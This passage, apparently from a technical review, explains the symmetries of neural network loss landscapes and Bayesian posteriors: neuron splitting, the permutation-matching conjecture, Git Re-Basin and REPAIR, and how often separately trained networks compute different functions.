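The route uses only two kinds of move. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can take any value without affecting the output. If two neurons have the same incoming weight, their total outgoing weight can be split between them in any proportion, because only the sum affects the output. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) calls the resulting symmetries neuron splitting and merging.

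A minimal network with three neurons has 3! = 6 isolated minima. With a fourth neuron, Şimşek and colleagues count 60 flat pieces, 24 in which one neuron has outgoing weight zero and 36 in which two neurons share an incoming weight. All 60 pieces belong to one connected set, so the higher count does not mean there are more separate minima.

A connected set of minima can still be hard to find. Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a network of four hidden neurons, then trained networks with five on that data from 50 random starts. Only a fraction of these runs reached a global minimum, whereas networks with 45 neurons consistently did. They attribute the failures to saddle points, which symmetry also creates in large numbers when a network is slightly overparametrized. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

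Their detailed theory covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations. It excludes ReLU, for which earlier work had already proved that the minima of sufficiently overparametrized networks are connected. It also concerns the loss without a prior. The prior matters because the sum of squares (last column of the table) rises from 15 to 24 partway along this route. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, that rise lowers the log density by 4.5, so the posterior density falls about 90-fold even though the fit never changes.

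### What survives under a Gaussian prior

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, study which connections remain once the prior is included. Their simplest example is a linear "1-M-1" network, with one input, M hidden neurons without an activation function, and one output:

f(x) = (w₁a₁ + … + w_M a_M)x = βx

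The network has 2M weights, but its function depends only on β, the inner product of the lists of incoming and outgoing weights. Applying the same rotation to both lists leaves β unchanged, so the network has a rotation symmetry as well as the rescaling, sign-flip and reordering symmetries.

A Gaussian prior with the same variance τ² for every weight preserves all of these symmetries except rescaling. For a fixed β, the density is highest where each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal magnitude and the total sum of squares is 2|β|.

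For β = 1 and one neuron, these best settings are two separate points, w = a = 1 and w = a = −1. With two neurons, they form a circle with no isolated peaks: the first neuron has both weights equal to cos φ and the second has both equal to sin φ, for any angle φ. Only the first neuron contributes to the output at φ = 0, and only the second does at φ = 90°. The function and the posterior density stay constant along the circle between these two settings.

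Adding neurons also changes the distribution of each weight. Suppose the data determine β exactly. Every weight has mean zero because of the sign-flip symmetry. The M products wₘaₘ add up to β and have the same mean because the neurons are interchangeable, so the covariance between a neuron's two weights is β/M. For β = 1, the covariance is 1 with one neuron and 0.01 with 100. As M grows, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance τ². Kobialka and colleagues plotted wₘ against aₘ and found two wings like a butterfly's for M = 1 and a round cloud resembling the prior for larger M. The data determine β equally well in both cases, but their effect is visible only in combinations of weights.

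### How ReLU neurons share a weight

The same sharing is possible in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. Suppose a neuron in a minimal network has the weight vector ω, made up of p incoming weights and one outgoing weight. A larger network can replace this neuron with k duplicates whose weights are √ρ₁·ω, …, √ρₖ·ω, where the shares ρ₁, …, ρₖ are nonnegative and sum to one. Scaling both the incoming and outgoing weights by √ρ multiplies a ReLU neuron's contribution by ρ, so the duplicates together contribute exactly what the original did. The sum of squared weights also stays the same.

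For example, a neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 2 can become two neurons with shares of 0.25 and 0.75, whose weights are (1, 1) and about (1.73, 1.73). The products still add up to 4 (1 + 3) and the squares to 8. A spare ReLU neuron can therefore replace another neuron without the dip in the tanh example.

Kobialka and colleagues derived how the posterior distributes the shares, given which neurons duplicate which. They follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

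ρ₁^(α−1) × … × ρₖ^(α−1)

If α = 1, all ways of dividing the weight are equally likely. Larger values favour equal shares and smaller ones favour uneven shares.

The value of α depends on how one measures probability on the manifold of equivalent settings, which has no volume in weight space. Measuring along the manifold gives α = 1/2, while measuring in a thin neighbourhood around it gives α = (p + 1)/2. In the neighbourhood, a duplicate with a longer weight vector has more room for small deviations in the p directions perpendicular to that vector, which favours settings in which no duplicate is very short. The second value is the relevant one for sampling because the posterior is a density over the whole weight space.

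With five inputs, α is 3, and the share of one of two duplicates has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image, the standard deviation is only 0.018. The manifold still contains every split, but nearly all the probability lies close to an even split.

The results for deeper networks are less specific. In a ReLU network without biases, two adjacent layers with the same number of weights and the same prior variance have the same expected sum of squared weights. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior around one solution also has the same variance as the prior in any direction where a small change of weights leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged.

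### What sampling experiments found

Kobialka and colleagues tested these predictions with an unusually large number of samples. They used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons each and started every chain from a separately trained network. They drew 10 million samples from 10,000 chains on the airfoil dataset, which covers aircraft wing noise, and 8 million samples from 8,000 chains on the ionosphere dataset, a radar classification task. For comparison, they also drew 8 million samples from the posterior of a small network with one hidden layer on the airfoil data.

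The small network's weights showed sharply separated symmetric patterns. In the larger networks, weights in the middle layers had smooth distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while weights in the first and last layers were often concentrated or had several peaks. Kobialka and colleagues take the absence of gaps as a sign that the posterior is smooth and connected.

Pooled distributions of one or two weights cannot show that the modes are connected. Even if the posterior consisted only of isolated copies of one solution with its neurons reordered, pooling thousands of chains would produce a spread-out distribution, because in a layer of 16 neurons, each neuron's weights would appear at any given position in one-sixteenth of the copies.

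They tested more directly for redundant neurons in networks with one hidden layer. For individual posterior samples, they grouped neurons that responded similarly to the training data and checked whether weight could move between neurons in a group without changing the outputs beyond a constant shift. In larger networks, this was possible in nearly every sample. The result is evidence for continuous families of nearly equivalent weight settings around individual samples, but not for a path connecting all copies.

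Movement within single chains also differs between layers. In a seven-layer network, Sommer and colleagues found that ten chains stayed on disconnected modes in the first layer, spread out and overlapped in deeper layers, and became concentrated again in the output layer. They suggest that the input and output constrain the neurons next to them, while neurons in between can exchange roles more easily. They also stress that connectedness in practice depends on the prior, the data and the sampler, and that two modes joined by a path will still appear separate if a chain cannot cross the region of low density between them.

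Kobialka and colleagues added chains to the average one at a time and measured the log probability it gave to the test answers. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 chains, although small gains continued up to thousands of chains. This helps show how many chains an average needs. They also read it as further support for a connected posterior, but it leaves open whether the chains occupy one region or many. Predictive performance is evidence about the functions the networks compute, and isolated peaks that repeat a few functions would produce the same curve.

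### The limit of unlimited data

When data are scarce, a network's weights are uncertain partly because many functions fit the data. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, removes this source of uncertainty by letting the dataset grow without bound. The analysis assumes one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a Gaussian prior and correct specification, meaning that some setting of the weights computes the true function exactly. It also assumes that the smallest network that computes this function has M* neurons, with no two incoming weight vectors on the same line through the origin.

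If the trained network has exactly M* neurons, Rügamer's result is that the posterior becomes

p(θ | D) → (1/M*!) Σ δ(θ − π(θ*))

where θ* is the solution with the smallest sum of squares, the sum runs over all orderings π, and δ puts all the probability at one point. The posterior is then a set of M*! equally likely points, all with the same function. This treats rescaling as fully resolved by the prior. A fixed Gaussian prior should in principle leave some spread along each neuron's rescaling curve, although in Rügamer's simulations the variance within one ordering vanished as the data grew. The orderings stay separate in either case.

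With more than M* neurons, the posterior does not shrink to points, no matter how much data there is. Every neuron is either a duplicate of a true neuron or zero, and the data cannot determine how duplicates divide the true neuron's contribution. Suppose the true function needs two neurons, A and B, and the network has three. The network's neurons can be assigned to A and B in six ways: AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB. Each assignment gives a curve along which the split between the two duplicates varies. At each end of a curve, one duplicate contributes nothing, so it can start to duplicate the other true neuron. The six curves therefore join end to end in a closed ring that passes through every arrangement of A, B and a zero neuron. With a fourth neuron, the six curves become 14 two-dimensional patches.

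The ring is connected, but samplers rarely travel all the way around it. Different assignments meet only where some neuron's share is zero, and such settings are rare under the Dirichlet distribution. With five inputs and two duplicates, a given duplicate's share is below 1% in about one draw in 100,000. Rügamer shows that a chain almost surely never changes assignment if its updates vary smoothly with the weights and treat all neurons alike.

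Simulations were consistent with this even for a standard sampler that does not meet the smoothness condition. Rügamer generated between 64 and 16,384 examples from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons, then sampled networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden neurons. The expected number of switches between orderings was below one per chain in every setting. The chains moved within an assignment, and the shares closely followed the predicted Dirichlet distribution for groups of 2 to 14 duplicates.

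Rügamer proposes to count this remaining uncertainty about weights as epistemic uncertainty, although it has no effect on predictions.

The mechanism applies more widely than the exact results. The argument also covers biases, treated as weights on an additional constant input, and a layer inside a deep network can contain duplicates too. However, deep networks have other redundancies that Rügamer's theory does not describe, and a different prior could change how the shares are distributed. M* is also unknown for real datasets, and neurons that seem spare may be fitting finer details of the data.

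### Counting functions instead of peaks

For an overparametrized network, the factorial formulas still give the number of ways to reorder distinct neurons, but no longer give the number of separate peaks. In the example with A and B, adding a third neuron joins the two peaks of the minimal network into one ring. The useful count is the number of distinct functions, or of regions whose networks make different predictions.

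Counting different solutions also requires deciding how large a difference in predictions matters. Along the paths that Garipov and colleagues found, predictions change gradually from one trained network to another, with no obvious point where one function ends and the next begins. Once a researcher sets a threshold, two networks can count as different solutions even though a low-loss path connects them.

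## Do trained networks share one basin once their neurons are matched?

Curved paths of low loss often connect trained networks, but the loss usually rises steeply along the straight line between two networks from separate runs. One possible reason is that the two networks have similar neurons in a different order. If so, reordering one network's neurons to match the other's should lower the loss along the line. In wide networks it often does, and sometimes it removes the rise entirely.

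### The loss barrier and the permutation conjecture

The loss barrier between two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂ is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max { L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }, with α running from 0 to 1

where L is the loss. The part in square brackets is the value the loss would have if it changed at a constant rate from one end of the line to the other. Linear mode connectivity means that B is about zero.

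Two networks that compute the same function can still have a high loss barrier between them. In the earlier example of a network with its two neurons swapped, the original and swapped networks both output 1 at x = 2, but the network halfway between them outputs 2.5. If x = 2 with answer 1 is the only training example, the squared-error barrier is 1.5² = 2.25. Undoing the swap makes the two networks' parameters identical and removes the barrier. *Model Merging*, a 2026 overview, therefore describes the connectivity between trained networks as possibly "hidden rather than absent".

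Rahim Entezari and colleagues (2022) conjectured that nearly all trained networks share one basin once their neurons are matched, provided the networks are wide enough. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) state this conjecture formally in *REPAIR*. Under the conjecture, there is a set S of solutions, which training reaches with high probability, and a rule Q that assigns a permutation to each solution in S. For any θ₁ and θ₂ in S, the barrier between θ₂ and the reordered version of θ₁ is about zero.

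In this conjecture, the permutation depends only on θ₁, so the same reordered θ₁ must connect to every other network in S without those networks being reordered. Any two of those networks would then be joined by a path with a single bend, at the reordered θ₁. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out this consequence and distinguishes the conjecture from a weaker claim, in which the permutation may depend on both networks.

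Most experiments test the weaker claim that any two trained networks share a basin once their neurons are matched. For all trained networks to share one basin, a single permutation of each network would have to connect all of them at once. Success with pairs does not guarantee this, and an attempt to align five networks jointly failed, as the section on ensembles describes.

### Matching neurons by their weights

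The functions f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from the opening section show how matching works. Both fit the training points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Network A computes f with the neurons (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), where the numbers are again the incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight. The second neuron has no effect because its outgoing weight is 0. Network B computes g with the neurons (1, −1, −1) and (1, 0, 1).

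Weight matching looks for the order of B's neurons that puts B's weights closest to A's. Reordering does not change the size of B's weights, so this is the order with the largest inner product between the two lists of weights. Each possible pair of neurons gets a score, the inner product of its weights:

| | B's first neuron (1, −1, −1) | B's second neuron (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A's first neuron (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
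| A's second neuron (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

Keeping B's order gives a total of 0 + 1 = 1, and swapping its neurons gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the method swaps them. Finding the best one-to-one pairing in such a table is called the linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms solve it exactly even for large tables.

Deep networks are harder, because the order of one layer affects the scores in the next. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proved that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard once there is more than one hidden layer, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a constant factor of the best total. They settle for improving one layer at a time:

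1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all other layers fixed.
3. Score each pair of neurons in that layer by the inner product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights.
4. Solve the assignment problem and reorder the layer.
5. Repeat for the other layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

The procedure needs no data and always stops, usually after seconds or a few minutes, but it may not find the best pairing. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried activation matching, which pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training examples, and a slower method that trains the permutation to lower the loss halfway along the line. The slower method worked best, by a fairly small margin.

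All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching produced the first zero-barrier connection between independently trained ResNets, but only when the networks were very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the necessary width is 32 times the standard for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. Matching failed early in training and for some combinations of optimizer and learning rate.

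Such failures cannot refute the conjecture, because a ResNet-18 has about 10^5934 orderings and a search can miss a good one. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no permutation can connect linearly, but ordinary training does not produce them, so the conjecture is limited to solutions that ordinary training reaches. Baturin (2026) reports in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* that Ferbach and colleagues have proved a version of the conjecture for sufficiently wide networks.

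### Why averaging matched neurons shrinks their signal

In deep networks, some of the barrier comes from a side effect of averaging. Suppose two matched neurons have the same variance across inputs, before the activation function, and a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

(1 + r)/2 × the variance of either neuron

When the matched neurons are identical, r = 1 and no variance is lost. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4 between matched neurons, which leaves 70% of the variance. If every layer lost the same share, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. The exact calculation holds only for the first layer, but in a 35-layer fully connected network they measured a variance close to zero by the end, which means the network's output hardly depends on its input.

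Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of those in the two original networks. For a matched pair of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy at the midpoint from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the originals. For ResNet-50s on ImageNet, midpoint accuracy rose from below 1% to 56.5%, which left a barrier of 20.1 percentage points. Doubling the width reduced that barrier to 12.9 points.

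The same effect explains a conflict between earlier results. Singh and Jaggi reported in 2020 that a more flexible matching method left a barrier of 16 points between ResNet-18s, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero. The results differed because Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced the usual batch normalization with layer normalization, which rescales activations for each input and so counteracts the shrinkage. At eight times the standard width, Jordan and colleagues measured a midpoint accuracy of 90.3% with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization, both before repair.

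A repaired network no longer lies on the straight line between the matched networks, because its weights have been rescaled. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the original conjecture. Correctly matched copies of one network would have a correlation of 1. The correlation here was 0.4, so unless the matching was poor, these networks were not close to being copies.

### Very wide networks can connect without matching

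The usual explanation for the role of width was that wider networks offer more permutations to choose from. Ito and colleagues trained pairs of very wide networks, averaged their weights without permuting them, and compared the accuracy of the averaged network with that of the originals. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Networks and data | Width | Without matching | With weight matching |
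|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.47 | 4.93 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.31 | 7.00 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.69 | 5.14 |

Matching helped only on MNIST. The results vary a lot between pairs, with standard deviations of up to 4.4 points, so the table is better evidence that matching was unnecessary here than that it did harm. Randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging also made little difference.

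The result depends on how the networks were trained. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. When Ito and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Strong weight decay and wide layers both produce low-rank weight matrices, in which a small part of each layer determines most of its output.

A network with one hidden layer and no biases shows why this matters. Suppose A uses only the first half of the layer and B only the second half, with all other weights at zero. Averaging halves every incoming and every outgoing weight, so each network's contribution shrinks to a quarter:

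output of the averaged network = ¼f_A(x) + ¼f_B(x)

This is half the ensemble's average prediction. The averaged network runs both computations side by side, and each further layer halves the output again. In trained networks the separation is only approximate, but it improves with width. When the networks are wider, their active neurons overlap less, and one network's weights respond weakly to the other's activations. Ito and colleagues call the ideal case, with no response at all, reciprocal orthogonality.

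Shrinking all the class scores by the same factor leaves the predicted label unchanged but makes the network less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores with a fitted constant (temperature calibration) before measuring the loss barrier, which approached zero only with this correction. The posterior density at the midpoint depends on the uncorrected loss, so two networks can be connected by this measure and still be separated by a region of low posterior density.

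### Reordering neurons to keep two networks apart

If averaging works because the two networks' computations interfere little with each other, a permutation could be chosen to reduce that interference. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, search for the order of B's neurons that minimizes the response of each network's weights to the other's activations. Weight matching does nearly the opposite, since it pairs similar neurons. The table compares accuracies (in %) at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs.

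| Networks and data | Originals | No reordering | Weight matching | Reduced interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| VGG-11 at standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20 at 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11 at 2× width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |

The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 needed no extra width, so the 16-fold widening in the previous experiment was not essential.

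Ito and colleagues also used the method to merge networks trained on different tasks, one on MNIST digits and the other on Fashion-MNIST clothing. They added the reordered weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinkage. The merged network's class scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of the two-network ensemble. A digit classifier and a clothing classifier compute different functions, so a successful merger does not show that two networks have learned the same function.

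### Architectures that give each neuron a fixed role

Matching is also unnecessary when corresponding neurons already sit in the same positions. In an ordinary layer, the random starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature. Some architectures limit this variation, for example by fixing a random subset of the weights at the same values in every run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, analyse when each neuron then has the same role across separate runs, a property they call neuron identifiability.

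Breaking the exact symmetry is not enough, because every neuron may still be able to learn every feature. A neuron that receives no input from one pixel, for example, can often recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels. The important quantity is the smallest weight norm with which a neuron can compute a given feature on the inputs it actually receives. Bürgin and colleagues call this norm the cost.

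Suppose a feature needs an effective weight of 2, and the architecture multiplies the trainable weight of one neuron by 1 and that of another by 0.1. The trainable weight must then be 2 in the first neuron and 20 in the second, so the weight decay penalties are in the ratio 4 to 400. Training will tend to place the feature in the neuron with the smaller penalty in every run. If the penalties are similar, the placement again varies by chance from run to run. This explains why some symmetry-breaking designs produced networks that connect without their neurons being matched first, while others did not.

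### From single solutions to approximate posteriors

*On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (Rossi, Singh and Hannagan, 2023) replaced the single weight setting at each end of the line with a distribution fitted to the posterior by variational inference. Each distribution is a Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight. Two runs from different starting points give means m₀ and m₁ and standard deviations s₀ and s₁.

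Rossi and colleagues interpolated linearly between the means and standard deviations of the two distributions. At each of 25 points along this path, they measured the probability that the averaged prediction gave to the correct answers. They rejected the simpler option of mixing the two distributions in varying proportions because a mixture does not include the weights in between, so it cannot reveal a barrier there.

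Their matching method chooses the permutation P that minimises

‖m₀ − Pm₁‖² + ‖s₀ − Ps₁‖²

and works through the layers one at a time, as weight matching does. After matching, the barrier was zero for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nearly zero for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Without matching, performance fell sharply along the path. Changing the variance of the prior had no measurable effect once the networks were matched.

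Each of these Gaussians usually settles around one mode, so the experiment compares the regions around two solutions. It provides little evidence about parts of the posterior that neither run reached.

### One basin can hold different functions

Networks in one basin can compute different functions, so an ensemble of them need not be redundant. Reordering B's neurons leaves its output unchanged for every input, so every quantity calculated from the two networks' predictions is the same before and after matching, including their disagreement, their mutual information and the accuracy of their ensemble.

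Networks A and B from the matching example show this in numbers:

| | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| B's neurons | (1, −1, −1), (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1), (1, −1, −1) |
| Squared distance between A's and B's weights | 7 | 1 |
| Loss barrier (total squared error) | 0.5625 | 0 |
| Predictions of A and B at x = 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

Before matching, the network halfway between A and B outputs 0.25 at x = 1, where the correct output is 1. After matching, the networks on the line between them compute ReLU(x) − α·ReLU(x − 1), which fits both training points for every α. Matching removes the barrier, but A and B still differ by 1 at x = 2, where the networks along the line output every value from 2 to 1.

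Real networks behave in the same way. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20s at 16 times the standard width on CIFAR-10 and matched them in 50 pairs. The individual networks had an average accuracy of about 94.96%. Averaging the class scores of the two networks in each pair raised it to 95.79%, which would not have happened if the two were copies of each other.

The function also changes along the line between matched networks. Kiss and colleagues found two small peaks in accuracy, one about a tenth of the way from each end. The gain at these peaks averaged 0.18 percentage points. The gain disappeared for unmatched pairs and for steps in a random direction, so it depends on moving towards another trained network whose neurons are aligned. The networks at the peaks labelled about 120 of the 10,000 test images differently from the nearer trained network.

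A shared basin would mean that many apparently separate posterior modes are points in one region, once symmetry copies are set aside. A Gaussian prior would not split that region, unlike on the tanh route in the previous section, where the prior caused a dip. The sum of squared weights is convex, so along a straight line it never exceeds the weighted average of its values at the two ends. However, the loss barrier would have to be close to zero when summed over all training examples, not just per example.

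But a basin is defined by the loss, which is the same for functions that fit the data equally well, such as those of A and B. The members of an ensemble can therefore make different predictions even if they all lie in one basin.

Merging the members into one network discards the information about how their predictions differ. The merged network halfway between the matched A and B outputs 1.5 at x = 2. The ensemble's average is also 1.5, but its members predict 1 and 2, which shows that the data did not determine the answer.

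## Do independently trained networks compute different functions?

Two trained networks can share a basin and still compute different functions, so the only way to tell whether they do is to compare their predictions. Image classifiers of ordinary size almost never give the same predictions after separate training runs. It is less clear whether each run learns a different rule for classifying images or all runs learn roughly the same rule and differ only in scattered mistakes.

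### Why the number of copies does not settle the question

A ResNet-18 has 10^5934 copies of every solution, but this number doesn't show whether two runs will find the same one, because it cancels out. An ensemble may therefore average different functions even if most modes are copies, and two runs may still find the same solution despite the number of copies.

Suppose training reaches functional mode i with probability pᵢ, and all C copies of that mode are equally likely. Each copy then has probability pᵢ/C. Two independent runs reach the same copy of mode i with probability C × (pᵢ/C)² = pᵢ²/C, but they both reach mode i, in any copy, with probability pᵢ². Adding up over all functional modes gives

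probability of reaching the same copy = Σ pᵢ²/C

probability of reaching the same function = Σ pᵢ²

For example, suppose training reaches three functional modes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two independent runs then reach the same function with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. In a network with three tanh neurons, each mode has 48 copies, so the probability that both runs reach the same copy is 0.38/48, or about 0.008. With 128 tanh neurons and the same three mode probabilities, the probability of reaching the same copy is about 3 × 10^−255, but the probability of reaching the same function is still 0.38.

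The probabilities pᵢ depend on the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Symmetry does not determine them, so researchers have to learn about them from experiments.

### Why training reaches every ordering equally often

The cancellation requires all copies of a mode to be equally likely. For copies that differ only in the order of their neurons, this follows from the result of Laurent and colleagues, described earlier, that reordering the starting weights only reorders the solution that training reaches.

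Their proof starts from the gradient. Let π be a reordering. The loss does not change, so L(πθ) = L(θ) for every θ, and differentiating both sides gives ∇L(πθ) = π∇L(θ). In other words, reordering the network reorders its gradient in the same way. A step of size γ from πθ therefore leads to

πθ − γ∇L(πθ) = π(θ − γ∇L(θ))

This is the result of a step from θ, reordered. The same holds for every later step, as long as both runs use the same batches of examples in the same order.

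Every ordering of the starting weights is equally likely, so training is as likely to end at a solution θ* as at its reordered copy πθ*.

On a real computer, the two runs match only approximately, because rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms. These tiny differences can grow during training until the two runs end at different functions. The probabilities should still be equal, since there is no obvious way for rounding to favour one ordering over another.

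### Disagreement between runs and within one run

Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: a small one with a test accuracy of 64%, a medium one with 71%, and a ResNet-20 with 90%. They saved checkpoints during each run, which let them compare networks from the same run with networks from different random starts.

The weights of separate runs had a cosine similarity near zero. Copies of one network with reordered hidden units would have almost as low a similarity while computing the same function, so the evidence about functions comes from the predictions. Checkpoints from one run mostly agreed on labels, whereas networks from separate runs disagreed on many more, and by about the same amount for every pair of runs.

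Fort and colleagues then used a diversity–accuracy plane to plot each network's disagreement with a reference network, divided by the error rate as described earlier, against its accuracy.

They also calculated how much disagreement to expect in two idealized cases. Let a* be the accuracy of the reference network, a the accuracy of the other network, and c the number of classes. If the two networks' mistakes are unrelated, the fraction of labels on which they differ is

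upper limit = a*(1 − a) + a(1 − a*) + (1 − a)(1 − a*)(c − 2)/(c − 1)

The first two terms cover images that only one network classifies correctly. The last covers images that both get wrong in different ways. The lower limit describes a network that merely repeats the reference network's labels, with random changes that reduce its accuracy to a:

lower limit = (c − 1)(a* − a)/(ca* − 1)

For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, the upper limit for disagreement is 18.9% and the lower limit is zero, the value for a symmetry copy.

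Among networks sampled near one trained solution, disagreement rose largely because accuracy fell. Networks from separate runs had both high accuracy and high disagreement, although they stayed below the upper limit. The gap between the two groups was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Fort and colleagues also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) on images from SVHN (photographed house numbers). They measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for an equally weighted ensemble equals the mutual information defined in the opening section. The divergence was 0.384 between separate runs and 0.153 within one run. Their printed formula sums the members' contributions without dividing by the number of members, so the ratio of about 2.5 is easier to interpret than either value.

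These experiments are good evidence that separate training runs produce functions that differ on test inputs. The claim that random starts explore "entirely different modes" is too strong if it refers to predictions, because two networks with 90% accuracy must agree on at least 80% of the test images.

The experiments do not show that each run learned a different rule. Checkpoints from one run share a history and probably many accidental mistakes, so they would agree with each other more than separate runs do, whether or not the runs learned different rules.

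### A thousand ResNet-18s

Occasional duplicates are easy to miss in a comparison of only a few runs. Laurent and colleagues compared 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, which form 499,500 pairs. For each pair, they averaged the mutual information over the CIFAR-100 test images and, separately, over SVHN images.

On CIFAR-100, the pairs' values ranged from about 0.10 to 0.12. No pair came close to zero, the value for exact copies. On SVHN, the values varied more, from about 0.15 to 0.35. The two measures were not significantly correlated, so pairs that disagreed more on the familiar CIFAR-100 images did not tend to disagree more on SVHN's house numbers. Much smaller networks sometimes reach nearly the same function, as the next section describes.

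The disagreement could be distributed across the images in different ways and still average 0.11. The two networks could make confident, opposite predictions on 30% of the images, like the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) in the opening section, and agree on the rest. They could also disagree mildly on most images.

If no two of the 1,000 networks share a function, this gives a lower bound on the number of functional modes. The calculation is the same as for shared birthdays. With K equally likely modes, the probability that n runs all reach different ones is

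(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (n − 1)/K) ≈ exp(−n(n − 1)/(2K))

For n = 1,000, this probability is below 5% whenever K is less than about 167,000, so the absence of coincidences implies at least that many functional modes at 95% confidence. If some modes were more likely to be reached than others, coincidences would be more likely, so there would have to be even more modes. No single mode could account for more than about 0.47% of runs either, because at least two of the 1,000 would then probably have reached it.

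The experiment cannot give an upper bound on the number of modes. If there were a million equally likely modes, 1,000 runs would have a 61% chance of all reaching different ones, and if there were far more modes, the runs would almost certainly all differ.

The lower bound depends heavily on what counts as "the same function". If two networks are the same only when their mutual information is below 0.05, the experiment contains no coincidences and the bound is 167,000. If the threshold is 0.15, all 499,500 pairs are coincidences and a single functional mode is enough to explain the results. Most of this change happens between thresholds of 0.10 and 0.12, and the data don't favour any value in that range.

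If training chose among a few distinct rules, some pairs of networks would share a rule and others would not, so the values should form separate groups. The narrow spread instead suggests either a very large number of rules or one shared rule with different mistakes in every run, much as identical coins give different sequences of tosses.

### A single changed bit

The amount of disagreement hardly depends on how different the starting points are. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-14s on CIFAR-10, varying one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each source. The average disagreement between runs was 10.7% when only the starting weights changed, 10.6% when only the order of the examples changed, and 10.5% when the only variation came from small rounding differences in the graphics processor's software.

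They then kept everything fixed except one randomly chosen weight in the first layer, which they changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, in one case from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three epochs, the accuracy of two such networks differed by more than 10 percentage points. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate, but across 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed almost as much as networks that shared only the training recipe. The table gives the average disagreement in percent.

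| Network and data | All sources of randomness varied | One bit changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7 | 20.6 |
| Recurrent language model, Penn Treebank | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The test predictions of linear models, whose loss has no separate minima, did not change at all. The instability already appeared in networks with one hidden layer.

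This explains why studies that try to rank the sources of randomness reach conflicting results. Fort and colleagues, for example, found that random starting weights mattered more than the order of the examples. If any small change produces nearly the full amount of disagreement, the effects of these sources may differ too little to rank. Fort and colleagues also saw the effect of rounding. Runs with the same starting weights and batches gave identical predictions on TPUs but different ones on GPUs, whose calculations are not exactly repeatable.

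In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, perturbed one copy, and continued training both with identical batches. Perturbing a single weight early in training reliably led to a loss barrier between the final networks, but the same perturbation later did not.

The effect faded more slowly in Summers and Dinneen's experiments. Accuracy varied nearly as much between runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs as between runs that differed from the start. The two experiments measured different things, and their results are compatible because networks in the same basin can still make different mistakes.

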